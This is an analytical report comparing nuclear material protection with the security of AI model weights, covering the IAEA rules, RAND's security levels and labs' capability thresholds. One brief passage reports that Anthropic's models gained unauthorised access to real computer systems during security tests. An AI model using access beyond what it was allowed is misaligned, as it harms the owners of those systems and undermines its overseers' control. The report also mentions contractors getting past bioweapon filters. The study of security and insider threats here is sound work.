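# How Fissile Material and AI Model Weights Differ, and What the Differences Mean for Security Cooperation

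## What fissile material, model weights and nuclear security are

Fissile material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. Model weights are the file of numbers, set by training, that a computer needs to run an AI model. Both cost a great deal to produce, and a thief who takes either avoids most of that cost. States have cooperated since the 1970s to keep fissile material from thieves, and now do so through a treaty, shared guidance and visits by invited experts. Several writers on AI policy propose that governments and frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, protect weights in similar ways.

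### Fissile material

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235, which can, makes up about 0.7 per cent, and an enrichment plant has to raise that share. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes producing enriched uranium as lengthy, difficult and expensive. If a state already has an enrichment plant, the plant's capacity largely determines the state's "breakout time", the shortest period in which it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a chemical plant must then separate it from the spent fuel.

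A group without such a plant would have to steal the material or buy it from someone who had stolen it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Lackner and Kara (2025) judge that a non-state actor probably could not build a modern weapon but might manage a crude device using information that is already public. Access to nuclear material is therefore the main bottleneck. Sastry and colleagues note that in recent cases of proliferation, design information has often not been enough to produce a bomb. Much of nuclear physics can therefore be public as long as states control the material. Sastry and colleagues count no instance of nuclear terrorism in nearly eighty years and attribute this partly to the control regimes. The size of the regimes' contribution is hard to know because few groups seem to have tried.

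### Model weights

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, which start at arbitrary values. During training, the developer's computers feed the model text or other data, measure how far its predictions miss, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of these steps, the developer stops training and saves the weights as a file.

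Training is the expensive part. Sastry and colleagues roughly estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and would cost about $100 million on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs at most 990 × 10¹² operations a second, and perhaps 30 per cent of that in practice, so the training run would take nearly 19 million chip-hours at $5.60 each. The estimate excludes staff, data and failed experiments, and frontier models have grown since. If the trends of early 2024 continued, training a single state-of-the-art model would cost about 2.2 per cent of US GDP in 2032, though Sastry and colleagues add that only immense returns would make such spending possible.

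Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, means passing an input through the weights to get an output. It takes much less computing power than training the model. It requires the weights, software that fits the model's design, and chips with enough memory to hold the weights. A frontier model needs a server with several specialised AI chips, which is much more powerful than a laptop but far smaller than the data centre that trained the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Nevo and colleagues, researchers at the policy institute RAND, on what this means for security. They write that weights embody computing, data and algorithmic work, and that in some cases whoever acquires them can use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

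Theft of a file also differs from theft of metal because the owner still has the file afterwards. Copies cost almost nothing to make, and each one works as well as the original. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Users can then modify these open-weight models or remove their safeguards without asking permission. Nobody can guard weights once they are published, so cooperation against theft concerns only the weights that developers keep private.

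### Nuclear security, safeguards and export control

Nuclear security means measures against theft, sabotage and illegal transfer of nuclear material, mainly by non-state actors. The state is responsible for these measures, writes the rules and licenses the operators.

Safeguards are international verification that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons, so the suspected party is the state itself. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that states must declare how much nuclear material they hold and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then check the declarations by measuring material on site, verifying facility layouts and keeping the facilities under surveillance. An earlier version of the system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear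 weapons despite the inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the system as a result.

Export control governs what a supplier may sell abroad, to whom and on what conditions. States that supply nuclear goods coordinate their controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Such coordination works best when few firms can make the item. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the group's list, and note that some steps in AI chip production depend on a single company.

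The three overlap in practice. An operator's plutonium inventory helps the operator notice a theft and an inspector notice a diversion. A US regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, ties exports to security by requiring physical protection in the recipient country at least comparable to the IAEA's recommendations. But the difference in who is under suspicion matters a great deal when applying nuclear practice to AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a plan for several states to train a model jointly and perhaps transfer its weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country. Monitors would then watch the licence holders for copying, much as inspectors watch power plants for diversion of uranium and plutonium. This is a safeguards arrangement because the monitors distrust the holders of the weights. A lab that hardens its own servers against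 hackers is doing the equivalent of nuclear security.

Security cooperation also needs less political agreement than safeguards do. Two governments may disagree completely about who should have a powerful model and still both want existing copies to stay where they are.

### The convention and the IAEA guidance

The treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which states adopted on 26 October 1979 and which dealt mainly with material in international transport. The attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted states to widen the treaty, and they adopted an amendment in Vienna on 8 July 2005. The Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005) opens with the convention's new title, which adds "nuclear facilities". According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-governmental organisation,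 the amendment extended protection to material in domestic use, storage and transport, and added protection against sabotage and cooperation among states to locate and recover stolen material.

The amendment entered into force on 8 May 2016, after two thirds of the parties had ratified it, which took almost eleven years. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists 136 parties. According to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*, the convention and its amendment are the only legally binding international undertakings on the physical protection of nuclear material and of nuclear facilities in peaceful use.

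The IAEA sets out the details in its *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, which practitioners know by its circular number, INFCIRC/225/Rev.5. The work began with a panel of experts that the IAEA's director general convened in 1972. The agency published INFCIRC/225 in 1975, and experts from the member states have revised it five times, most recently in 2011. States may depart from its recommendations, but DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, notes that some bilateral agreements make the document binding for nuclear material supplied under them. It covers only civil material, which excludes the stocks in weapons programmes.

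Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Security Recommendations on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials* (2012), a set of training slides on the fifth revision, lists twelve fundamental principles that the guidance shares with the amended convention. Under the first of them, responsibility for physical protection within a state rests entirely with that state. No international body guards anything. Arranged in the order in which a state and its operators would meet them, the requirements come down to six tasks:

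1. Define the threat. The state describes the attackers whom a protection system must be able to defeat, in a document known as the design basis threat. It has to consider insiders and cyberattacks as well as armed groups.
2. Grade the material. The state sorts nuclear material into categories I to III by type and quantity, and the strictest protection goes to Category I.
3. Account for it. Operators keep inventories, control access to the material and look for losses.
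4. Guard it. Operators place the most dangerous material inside nested areas with alarms and barriers, and a response force stands ready.
5. Respond to theft. The state and the operator prepare plans in advance for locating and recovering missing material.
6. Submit to review. National inspectors check compliance, and mock attackers test the guards in exercises. States also review the convention together at conferences, and a state may invite a peer review mission, in which outside experts assess its security and advise it confidentially.

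Guarding works only if sensors detect an intruder, someone assesses the alarm, and the response force arrives before the intruder completes the task. Sandia National Laboratories stress the need for assessment: "An alarm without assessment is not detection." Walls and locked doors seldom stop a determined attacker for good, but they slow the attacker down and give the guards more time to arrive.

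The fifth task became more prominent in 2011, when the fifth revision made locating and recovering missing material a separate objective, equal to preventing theft. The previous version had asked the state's protection system to support a search with information and technical help.

### Positions on the nuclear analogy

People who compare AI with nuclear technology disagree about what model weights correspond to. Arguello draws the most direct parallel in *The Blind Spot in AI Governance*, where she calls weights the "fissile core" of AI and argues that releasing them transfers operational power, with no kill switch afterwards.

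Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips to fissile material and model weights to secret weapons information. They propose a nonproliferation policy to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states. It combines controls on chips, protection of weights and research ideas, and safeguards in the AI systems that the public uses. The measures for weights are modelled on those that protect weapons secrets: staff vetting, need-to-know access, programmes against insider threats, and intelligence sharing between governments and companies. They also suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skill of an expert virologist. They do not expect any of these measures to keep out a superpower's spies.

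Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have a self-interested reason to cooperate on securing chips and weights, just as they do with fissile material. The United States wants Russia to keep track of its fissile material because nobody gains if it goes missing, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, the American Nunn–Lugar programme helped to contain unsecured stocks there. The argument is plausible for theft by terrorists but weaker where the likely thief is the rival government itself, a case that seldom arises with plutonium among states that already have bombs.

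Sastry and colleagues compare chips to centrifuges, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and a trained model to enriched uranium, but they find no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation for the release of model weights. The nearest candidate is the leak of a weapon design, which also spreads by copying, but a design without material has rarely undermined the nuclear regime. Published weights allow a person with moderate expertise in machine learning to bypass the computing that training requires. Like a weapon design, weights are easy to copy, but a design gives its holder little. Weights give their holder a great deal, as enriched uranium does, and uranium cannot be copied. Arguello's comparison therefore captures the danger of possession but misses the copying, while the comparison with secret information captures the copying but misses the danger of possession. This argument applies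 to published weights; a stolen copy may stay with the thief, who still has to find chips to run it on.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025), published in AI Frontiers, rejects the nuclear model most directly, for three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, whereas the most consequential use of nuclear fission is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Second, AI has no input that its holders can deny to others. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced ones to China, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. Third, the strategic value of an AI model rises by degrees with its performance, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old and crude one changes its position in the world. Horowitz and Kahn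 conclude that the nuclear regime works as an export cartel, which needs something that only its members control. They would rather build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

These are strong reasons against a regime that decides which states may have advanced AI, but much weaker reasons against guarding a particular model's weights. A lab can exclude others from its unpublished weights without a cartel, as long as nobody steals them. AI's general usefulness doesn't prevent this either. Horowitz and Kahn observe that companies profit from making models widely available, but a company can sell a model's outputs without releasing its weights (at some risk of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on those outputs). The objection still bears on whether the weights are worth protecting. If an open-weight model does nearly everything that the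 secret one does, a thief gains little, and expensive protection for the secret one is hard to justify.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and examines how scholars use the comparison. These scholars readily acknowledge that software is intangible, progress is fast, private firms lead development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement on the danger. They still use the comparison to borrow concepts such as deterrence, warn against approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike, and scholars can also learn from finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

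Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations from it, so writers who think the comparison worthless would seldom qualify. Her review therefore establishes how people use the analogy, but not that their advice is good. She sorts the literature into four problem areas: the early governance of new technologies, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Protection against theft is not one of the four, and the security of weights comes up under international strategy, as one lever among several.

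### A test for each practice

People designing a security arrangement can ask, for each nuclear practice, which property of fissile material it depends on and whether model weights have that property. The question of whether AI is like nuclear technology is too broad to guide their design.

Sastry and colleagues point out that detectors at a port can pick up uranium because it is radioactive, but border officials cannot find chips this way. Model weights are not radioactive either, and they need not pass through a port at all. The two-person rule, however, can be used for both plutonium and weights. It forbids anyone to be alone with the most sensitive material, because a single employee might steal it. That risk does not depend on the physical properties of plutonium, so a lab can apply the rule to the people who administer its servers.

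When a nuclear security practice depends on a property that model weights lack, it can't be applied to them unchanged, but its purpose may still be relevant. Radiation detectors at ports are meant to catch stolen material in transit, and a lab may have another way to notice that a file is leaving. Engineers can sometimes add the missing property. A file has no physical bulk to slow a thief down, but an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, can make the file slow to copy out.

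## Deciding which thieves to defend against

Designers of a protection system start by describing the thief, because the rest of the design depends on that description. A state that expects a dozen armed raiders needs stronger walls and more guards than one that expects a single dishonest technician. AI developers also have to decide which thieves to defend against, but nuclear security mostly leaves out the thief they fear most.

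### How a state writes a design basis threat

A design basis threat describes the intentions and capabilities of possible adversaries. The IAEA's 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, sets out the steps. The state first divides the work between its competent authorities, which include the nuclear regulator, and the operators. It then collects and analyses information about possible adversaries and records the result as a national threat assessment. That assessment is the basis for the design basis threat, which regulators and operators use to set requirements and design protection, partly by working through attack scenarios. The state has to keep both documents valid as threats change.

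A regulator can apply the finished document in two ways, or combine them. Under performance-based regulation, which suits operators with strong security staff of their own, the regulator describes the threat to the operator, and the operator has to show that its system would defeat it. Under prescriptive regulation, which suits operators without such staff, the regulator works out the necessary measures and orders the operator to adopt them.

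All IAEA member states had 120 days to comment on the draft, so they share a method for describing adversaries, but each state decides for itself who its adversaries are. Governments that want to cooperate on model weights could do the same, agreeing on how to describe a thief without showing each other what their intelligence services know.

### Why the state is the guardian

When the IAEA announced the guide, it named terrorists, criminals and extremists as examples of the threats. Insiders belong on the list too, but foreign governments usually aren't included, for practical reasons. A government that wants a bomb can try to build its own enrichment plant, whereas raiding another country's plutonium store would be an open attack on that country, and defending against that is the army's job. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage similarly argues that heavy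 spending on the security of finished weapons has made building one more cost-effective than stealing one.

A government might also misuse material it already holds, but that isn't theft, and safeguards deal with it. Nuclear security can therefore treat the state as the guardian. The state has police, intelligence services and legal authority, and it usually shares its neighbours' interest in preventing theft.

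Computer networks complicate this picture. Brundage notes that Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's enrichment complex at Natanz despite Iran's serious efforts to secure it. But this was sabotage rather than theft, and no state can steal plutonium through a network connection.

### Why labs fear foreign states

A foreign intelligence service can try to steal model weights over a network from its own offices and deny it afterwards. It also has a strong reason to try. RAND's report on securing weights (2024) put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) and noted that a thief might infer the model's design from the weights. A government can obtain the chips and engineers needed to use stolen weights more easily than a terrorist group can.

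States also put far more resources into the attempt. RAND cites testimony in which the FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea allegedly spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

The lab's own government may also try to steal the weights. RAND's estimates mostly assume that a foreign state is trying to copy them in secret. RAND expects labs to have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic organisations. A nuclear operator relies on its government to define the threat and send the response force. If a lab in such a country did the same, it would be relying on a government that might steal its weights.

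### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skills, and each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the corresponding class.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Who might attempt it | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random | Commercial security products; multifactor authentication; access logs |
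| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professionals; capable groups making a low-priority effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres; outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups; well-funded terrorists; disgruntled employees; industrial spies | Restricted access to weights; an insider threat programme; two independent security layers |
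| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | State-sponsored groups; intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; critical protections built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The few states that can mount them | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in the priority attackers give an operation as well as in the attackers' skill. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful. A lab therefore has to judge how badly a state wants its model. RAND is also more cautious about what SL5 can achieve. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim an SL5 system stops most of its attackers.

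To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND then placed each countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it counters. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for the three lower classes but feasible for states. A lab can reasonably ignore these eight unless it is preparing for attacks by states.

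Classes of attacker can differ widely in their chances of success. For example, RAND (2024) said when it announced the report that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance. These ratings are for a single operation against an ordinary technology company with SL1 protection, so a weak class of attacker can still be dangerous if it has many members making attempts. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one in ten attempts would succeed about 89 per cent of the time.

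SL3 covers attackers as different as a disgruntled engineer and a foreign crime syndicate. RAND groups them because a lab has to invest about the same amount to stop either. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Since 2026, labs have also had to count their own AI agents as possible insiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests.

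Each level of the RAND scale resembles a design basis threat with a protection plan attached, but no public authority chooses which level a lab must meet. RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and each lab decides for itself which attackers it will try to stop. Labs' choices can be surprisingly modest. In the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, reported that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. By RAND's definitions, SL2 does not cover crime syndicates or the company's own employees. Nevo also found no concrete security commitments in OpenAI's plans for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism more likely.

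### Where the labs stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters' summary, carried by Daily Sabah, attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. The rating is a judgement of how well the companies could resist an attack. Newmoney points out that it is not a finding that anyone has stolen a model.

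One critic, Brianna Rosen, said on the record that OpenAI and Anthropic were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta also reports Anthropic's reply that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports OpenAI's reply that the security of its models is among its main priorities and that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI.

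Two unnamed sources would be thin evidence by themselves, but Anthropic had already conceded much of the point. According to Gupta, the company acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and added that no leading developer had reached the required level. This admission is better evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. It fits a rating just below SL3, since that level covers some insiders. However, "sophisticated insiders" could mean a few senior engineers or could include staff at the cloud companies that host the weights. A threat description has to define such terms before anyone can test a system against it.

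The case against OpenAI depends more on the unnamed sources and on Rosen. The company had been tightening its security. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2025 Financial Times article, describes fingerprint scans at some doors, computers kept offline, and a rule that nothing connects to the internet without specific approval. These measures are consistent with a rating near SL3 but would not be enough for SL4, where RAND no longer trusts ordinary hardware or software for the most critical protections.

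### Whether anyone can keep out a state

Some people in AI think the labs should not even try to stop the most capable states. Brundage, who rejects this view, calls them "security doomers". By his account, they argue that an attacker has many ways in and needs only one to work. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's enrichment programme reportedly cost around a billion dollars, which shows how much a determined state will spend. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government, which had strong reasons to protect them. Strong security also slows research, and a company that lost half its speed to new precautions would fall behind its competitors. It could not require security clearances for everyone either, because many essential researchers are not citizens.

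Brundage proposes that labs protect less by giving up on most algorithmic secrets, since an engineer can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. Weights are easier to protect because the files are very large and hardly anyone needs direct access to them. Users and most researchers only have to send inputs to the model and receive outputs, so a lab could keep the weights in something like a vault and allow only certain kinds of traffic in and out. The aim is to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it.

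Neither of his two precedents settles the matter. The first is that nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on San Francisco or New York. That record mainly concerns terrorists and other non-state thieves, so it is weak evidence about foreign intelligence services. The second, the private keys that secure internet commerce, is a closer comparison because states would like to have them. But a key is small enough to keep inside a small dedicated device, while a frontier model has to run on large numbers of chips and serve many users at once. A state that had copied a key would also have good reason to hide the theft.

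Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state, and that the US would be years away from having one even if its security depended on it. He proposes that the US government fund research on secure hardware and software, build small pilot facilities that only run models, and later build full-scale data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. This would give the government the option of SL5 protection without requiring anyone to use it now.

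The two positions are compatible. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that ordinary commercial products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its experts disagreed about how much protection would be enough. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The evidence supports the doomers about today's labs, but it doesn't show that protection is impossible, because nobody has yet built the kind of facility that Brundage and Nevo describe. Developers have since begun writing an SL5 Standard with specific controls for such a facility.

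Cooperation could reduce the burden of strong security. Nevo observes that a lab that invests heavily in security by itself loses ground to competitors that do not. If all of them had to meet the same requirement, the delay would not change their relative positions. Labs in countries outside the agreement would still gain ground, so the requirement works best when it covers the main competitors.

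### The choice facing a cooperating group

Governments cooperating on weight security have to decide which thieves their agreement covers. They could limit it to non-state thieves, which corresponds roughly to SL3. Rivals can share this aim because neither benefits when a crime syndicate or terrorist group steals the other's model. The technical basis is also firmer, since RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed mainly over details of SL3, but disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5.

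The members could instead try to protect weights from one another as well, but that would limit what they can discuss. A lab that explains its defences in detail to a rival government helps that government plan a theft. A common threat description would also have to include what each member's own spies can do, and no intelligence service is likely to supply that. Allies can cooperate more closely against an outside state, although they too may spy on one another.

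Yet a group that cares only about terrorists can't ignore theft by states. After a theft, the file exists in two places, and the next thief can target the less protected copy. If a government steals a model from an SL4 lab and keeps it on an SL2 system, terrorists need only defeat SL2 security.

The sensible arrangement has two layers. In the first, all members, including rivals, would adopt protection against non-state thieves and help one another reach it. In the second, each member would build defences against states, either on its own or with close allies. Some conflict between rivals would remain, because every level of RAND's scale includes the measures of the levels below it, so helping a competitor reach SL3 also makes it somewhat harder to spy on. A government might accept that loss to leave criminals fewer places to steal from. If the December ratings are right, even the first layer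 would require work.

### How a low estimate goes unnoticed

A lab that underestimates its attackers may see no sign of the mistake. Suppose it prepares for professional criminals. Its monitoring catches them, and its records fill with failed attacks. If a state team evades the monitoring and copies the weights, the theft doesn't appear in those records, and the original file is still in place. The managers may then conclude that they have spent enough on security.

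RAND reports that most advanced groups that break into networks stay there for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate that counts only detected attacks will therefore be too low, and the error will be largest for the most capable attackers.

Few thefts of weights are publicly known, as Reuters noted when it reported on letters about weight security that US Representative Ro Khanna sent on 30 September 2026. RAND counts one case, or arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. These leaks came to light because the models appeared online. A spy who keeps the copy private leaves no such evidence, so we can infer little from the few known cases about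 how often states succeed.

Labs can miss lesser abuses as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights.

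A company that underestimates the threat has little commercial incentive to correct its estimate. Brundage notes that if the public never hears of a theft, the company may be unharmed while users and national security suffer. Nevo adds that companies bear only a fraction of the harm that a compromised AI system could cause. This is a good argument for a government to define the threat, as it does for nuclear operators. Rosen wants the labs to have access to classified threat assessments, and Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require them to do more.

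An official threat description can also be out of date. The IAEA published its first guide to design basis threats in 2009. The guide was based on 1999 recommendations that, according to an IAEA planning document, covered the protection of sensitive information but not computer security or cyber threats. The IAEA published a revised guide, which covers cyberattacks more fully, twelve years after the first. If a government took that long to revise its description of the people trying to steal model weights, it would be describing attackers from several AI generations earlier.

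## Grading nuclear material by quantity and models by capability

A state cannot afford the strictest protection for all of its uranium. After describing the potential thieves, it decides how much protection each item needs, which nuclear practitioners call the graded approach. The grade depends mainly on the type and quantity of nuclear material. AI developers grade a model by what it can do in tests, and that grade is much harder to determine than the mass of nuclear material.

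### The nuclear categories

The IAEA's recommendations sort material into Categories I to III with a table that also appears in the convention. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reprints it in *Appendix M to Part 110* of its regulations. These are the limits for plutonium and uranium that give off little radiation:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
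| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched above the natural level but below 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

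The figures for uranium count only uranium-235, so 10 kg of uranium-235 in fuel enriched to 5 per cent means 200 kg of uranium. Plutonium has the same limits whatever its mixture of isotopes, unless more than 80 per cent is plutonium-238. Category I begins well below the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

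Under the recommendations, operators should keep Category III material at least inside an area with limited access. Category II material needs a protected area with a physical barrier, intrusion detection and guards. Category I material needs an inner area within the protected area, and someone must watch the people working there at all times, for example under the two-person rule.

### Small lots, dilution and radiation

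Regulators add up small lots of material because a thief could take several at once. The NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* (special nuclear material) gives a formula for mixed lots. It adds the grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium to 2.5 times the combined grams of plutonium and uranium-233, a rarer fissile isotope. A total of 5,000 or more is Category I. The factor is 2.5 because the Category I threshold is 5 kg for uranium-235 alone and 2 kg for plutonium alone. If a store holds 3 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium, each lot alone would be Category II, but the total is 3,000 + 2,500 = 5,500, so the store needs Category I protection.

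Diluting enriched uranium with other uranium can lower its category. Six kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90 per cent is Category I. If an operator blends that uranium with natural uranium down to 15 per cent, the same 6 kg is Category III. The lower category is reasonable because a thief would need an enrichment plant to reverse the blending.

The table also lets a state move used reactor fuel down one category while the fuel gives off more than 1 gray of radiation per hour at one metre. Regulators used to call such material "self-protecting". Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, criticised this rule in 2014 in the Belfer Center's *What Kind of Material Needs What Level of Security?* He cited time-and-motion studies suggesting that this dose would not stop thieves who did not care about their health. The radiation would have to be tens of times stronger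 to disable a thief during the theft.

The IAEA has only partly corrected the rule. According to Bunn, Holgate and colleagues, in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, the 2011 revision left the table unchanged but added advice for cases where thieves may be willing to commit a malicious act. In those cases, states should "carefully consider" lowering the category only if the radiation would incapacitate the thieves before they could complete the act.

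### Materials that the table treats alike

In August 2002 the United States helped to fly 48 kg of uranium enriched to 80 per cent out of the Vinca research institute in Serbia. It contained about 38 kg of uranium-235, more than seven times the threshold for Category I, and 1,200 armed troops guarded it on the way to the airport. Yet Bunn notes in a post for the Belfer Center that the same material would have been Category III at a US Department of Energy site and would have needed hardly any security. The department also grades material by how hard it would be to turn into a bomb, which the international table mostly does not.

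Plutonium raises the same problem. *The Application of materials attractiveness in a graded approach to nuclear materials* compares pure plutonium oxide with fresh mixed-oxide fuel (MOX), in which plutonium is blended with uranium. The paper, from two US weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them, rates the oxide as highly attractive to a thief and the fuel as unattractive, because the fuel would take much more time and work to process. The table puts 2 kg of plutonium in Category I in either form. DFAT's *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards* finds that IAEA safeguards also treat nearly all plutonium alike, although some isotope mixtures suit weapons much better than others.

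Finer grading would save money on securing material that is hard to use in a bomb. Bunn and colleagues add that it would give operators a reason to convert their stocks into harder-to-use forms. But it is difficult to agree on which material is hard to use. When NRC staff proposed lower security for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that makes up less than 20 per cent of a mixture, Bunn objected that anyone able to build a bomb could probably also separate the material. The NRC itself concluded in the 1970s that separating plutonium from fresh MOX would need only modest facilities.

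Member states were already asking for a review of the table when the IAEA revised its recommendations in 1989. About thirty years later, Bunn and colleagues found no clear consensus on grading material by chemical form. The table has stayed crude partly because countries can agree on a weight more easily than on how hard a chemical process would be for a terrorist.

### Capability tiers

A model's size is a poor guide to what a thief could do with it, and a second copy of the same weights gives the thief no new ability. Developers therefore sort models into capability tiers.

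OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. For each kind it defines two thresholds:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without human intervention |
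| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting significant flaws | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writes working attacks without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

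Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose latest version took effect on 26 May 2026. One threshold concerns help with producing novel chemical or biological weapons, and the May version revised it to fit the threat better. Another concerns AI research and is met when AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace take one year. Anthropic clarified this definition five weeks after publishing it because readers could take it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity.

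Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's requires a twofold speedup and OpenAI's Critical example requires a fivefold speedup, so a model could cross one threshold without crossing the other.

### Which tiers set a level of weight security

A model that reaches OpenAI's High tier in any of the three areas still needs security controls that meet what the framework calls the High standard. However, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, the company does not discuss which attackers it plans to withstand. Without that information, an outsider cannot easily match the High standard to one of RAND's security levels.

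Critical, the highest tier, had no security standard when OpenAI published the framework. The company promised to halt development of any model that reached Critical until it had specified one. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework after deciding that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that tier.

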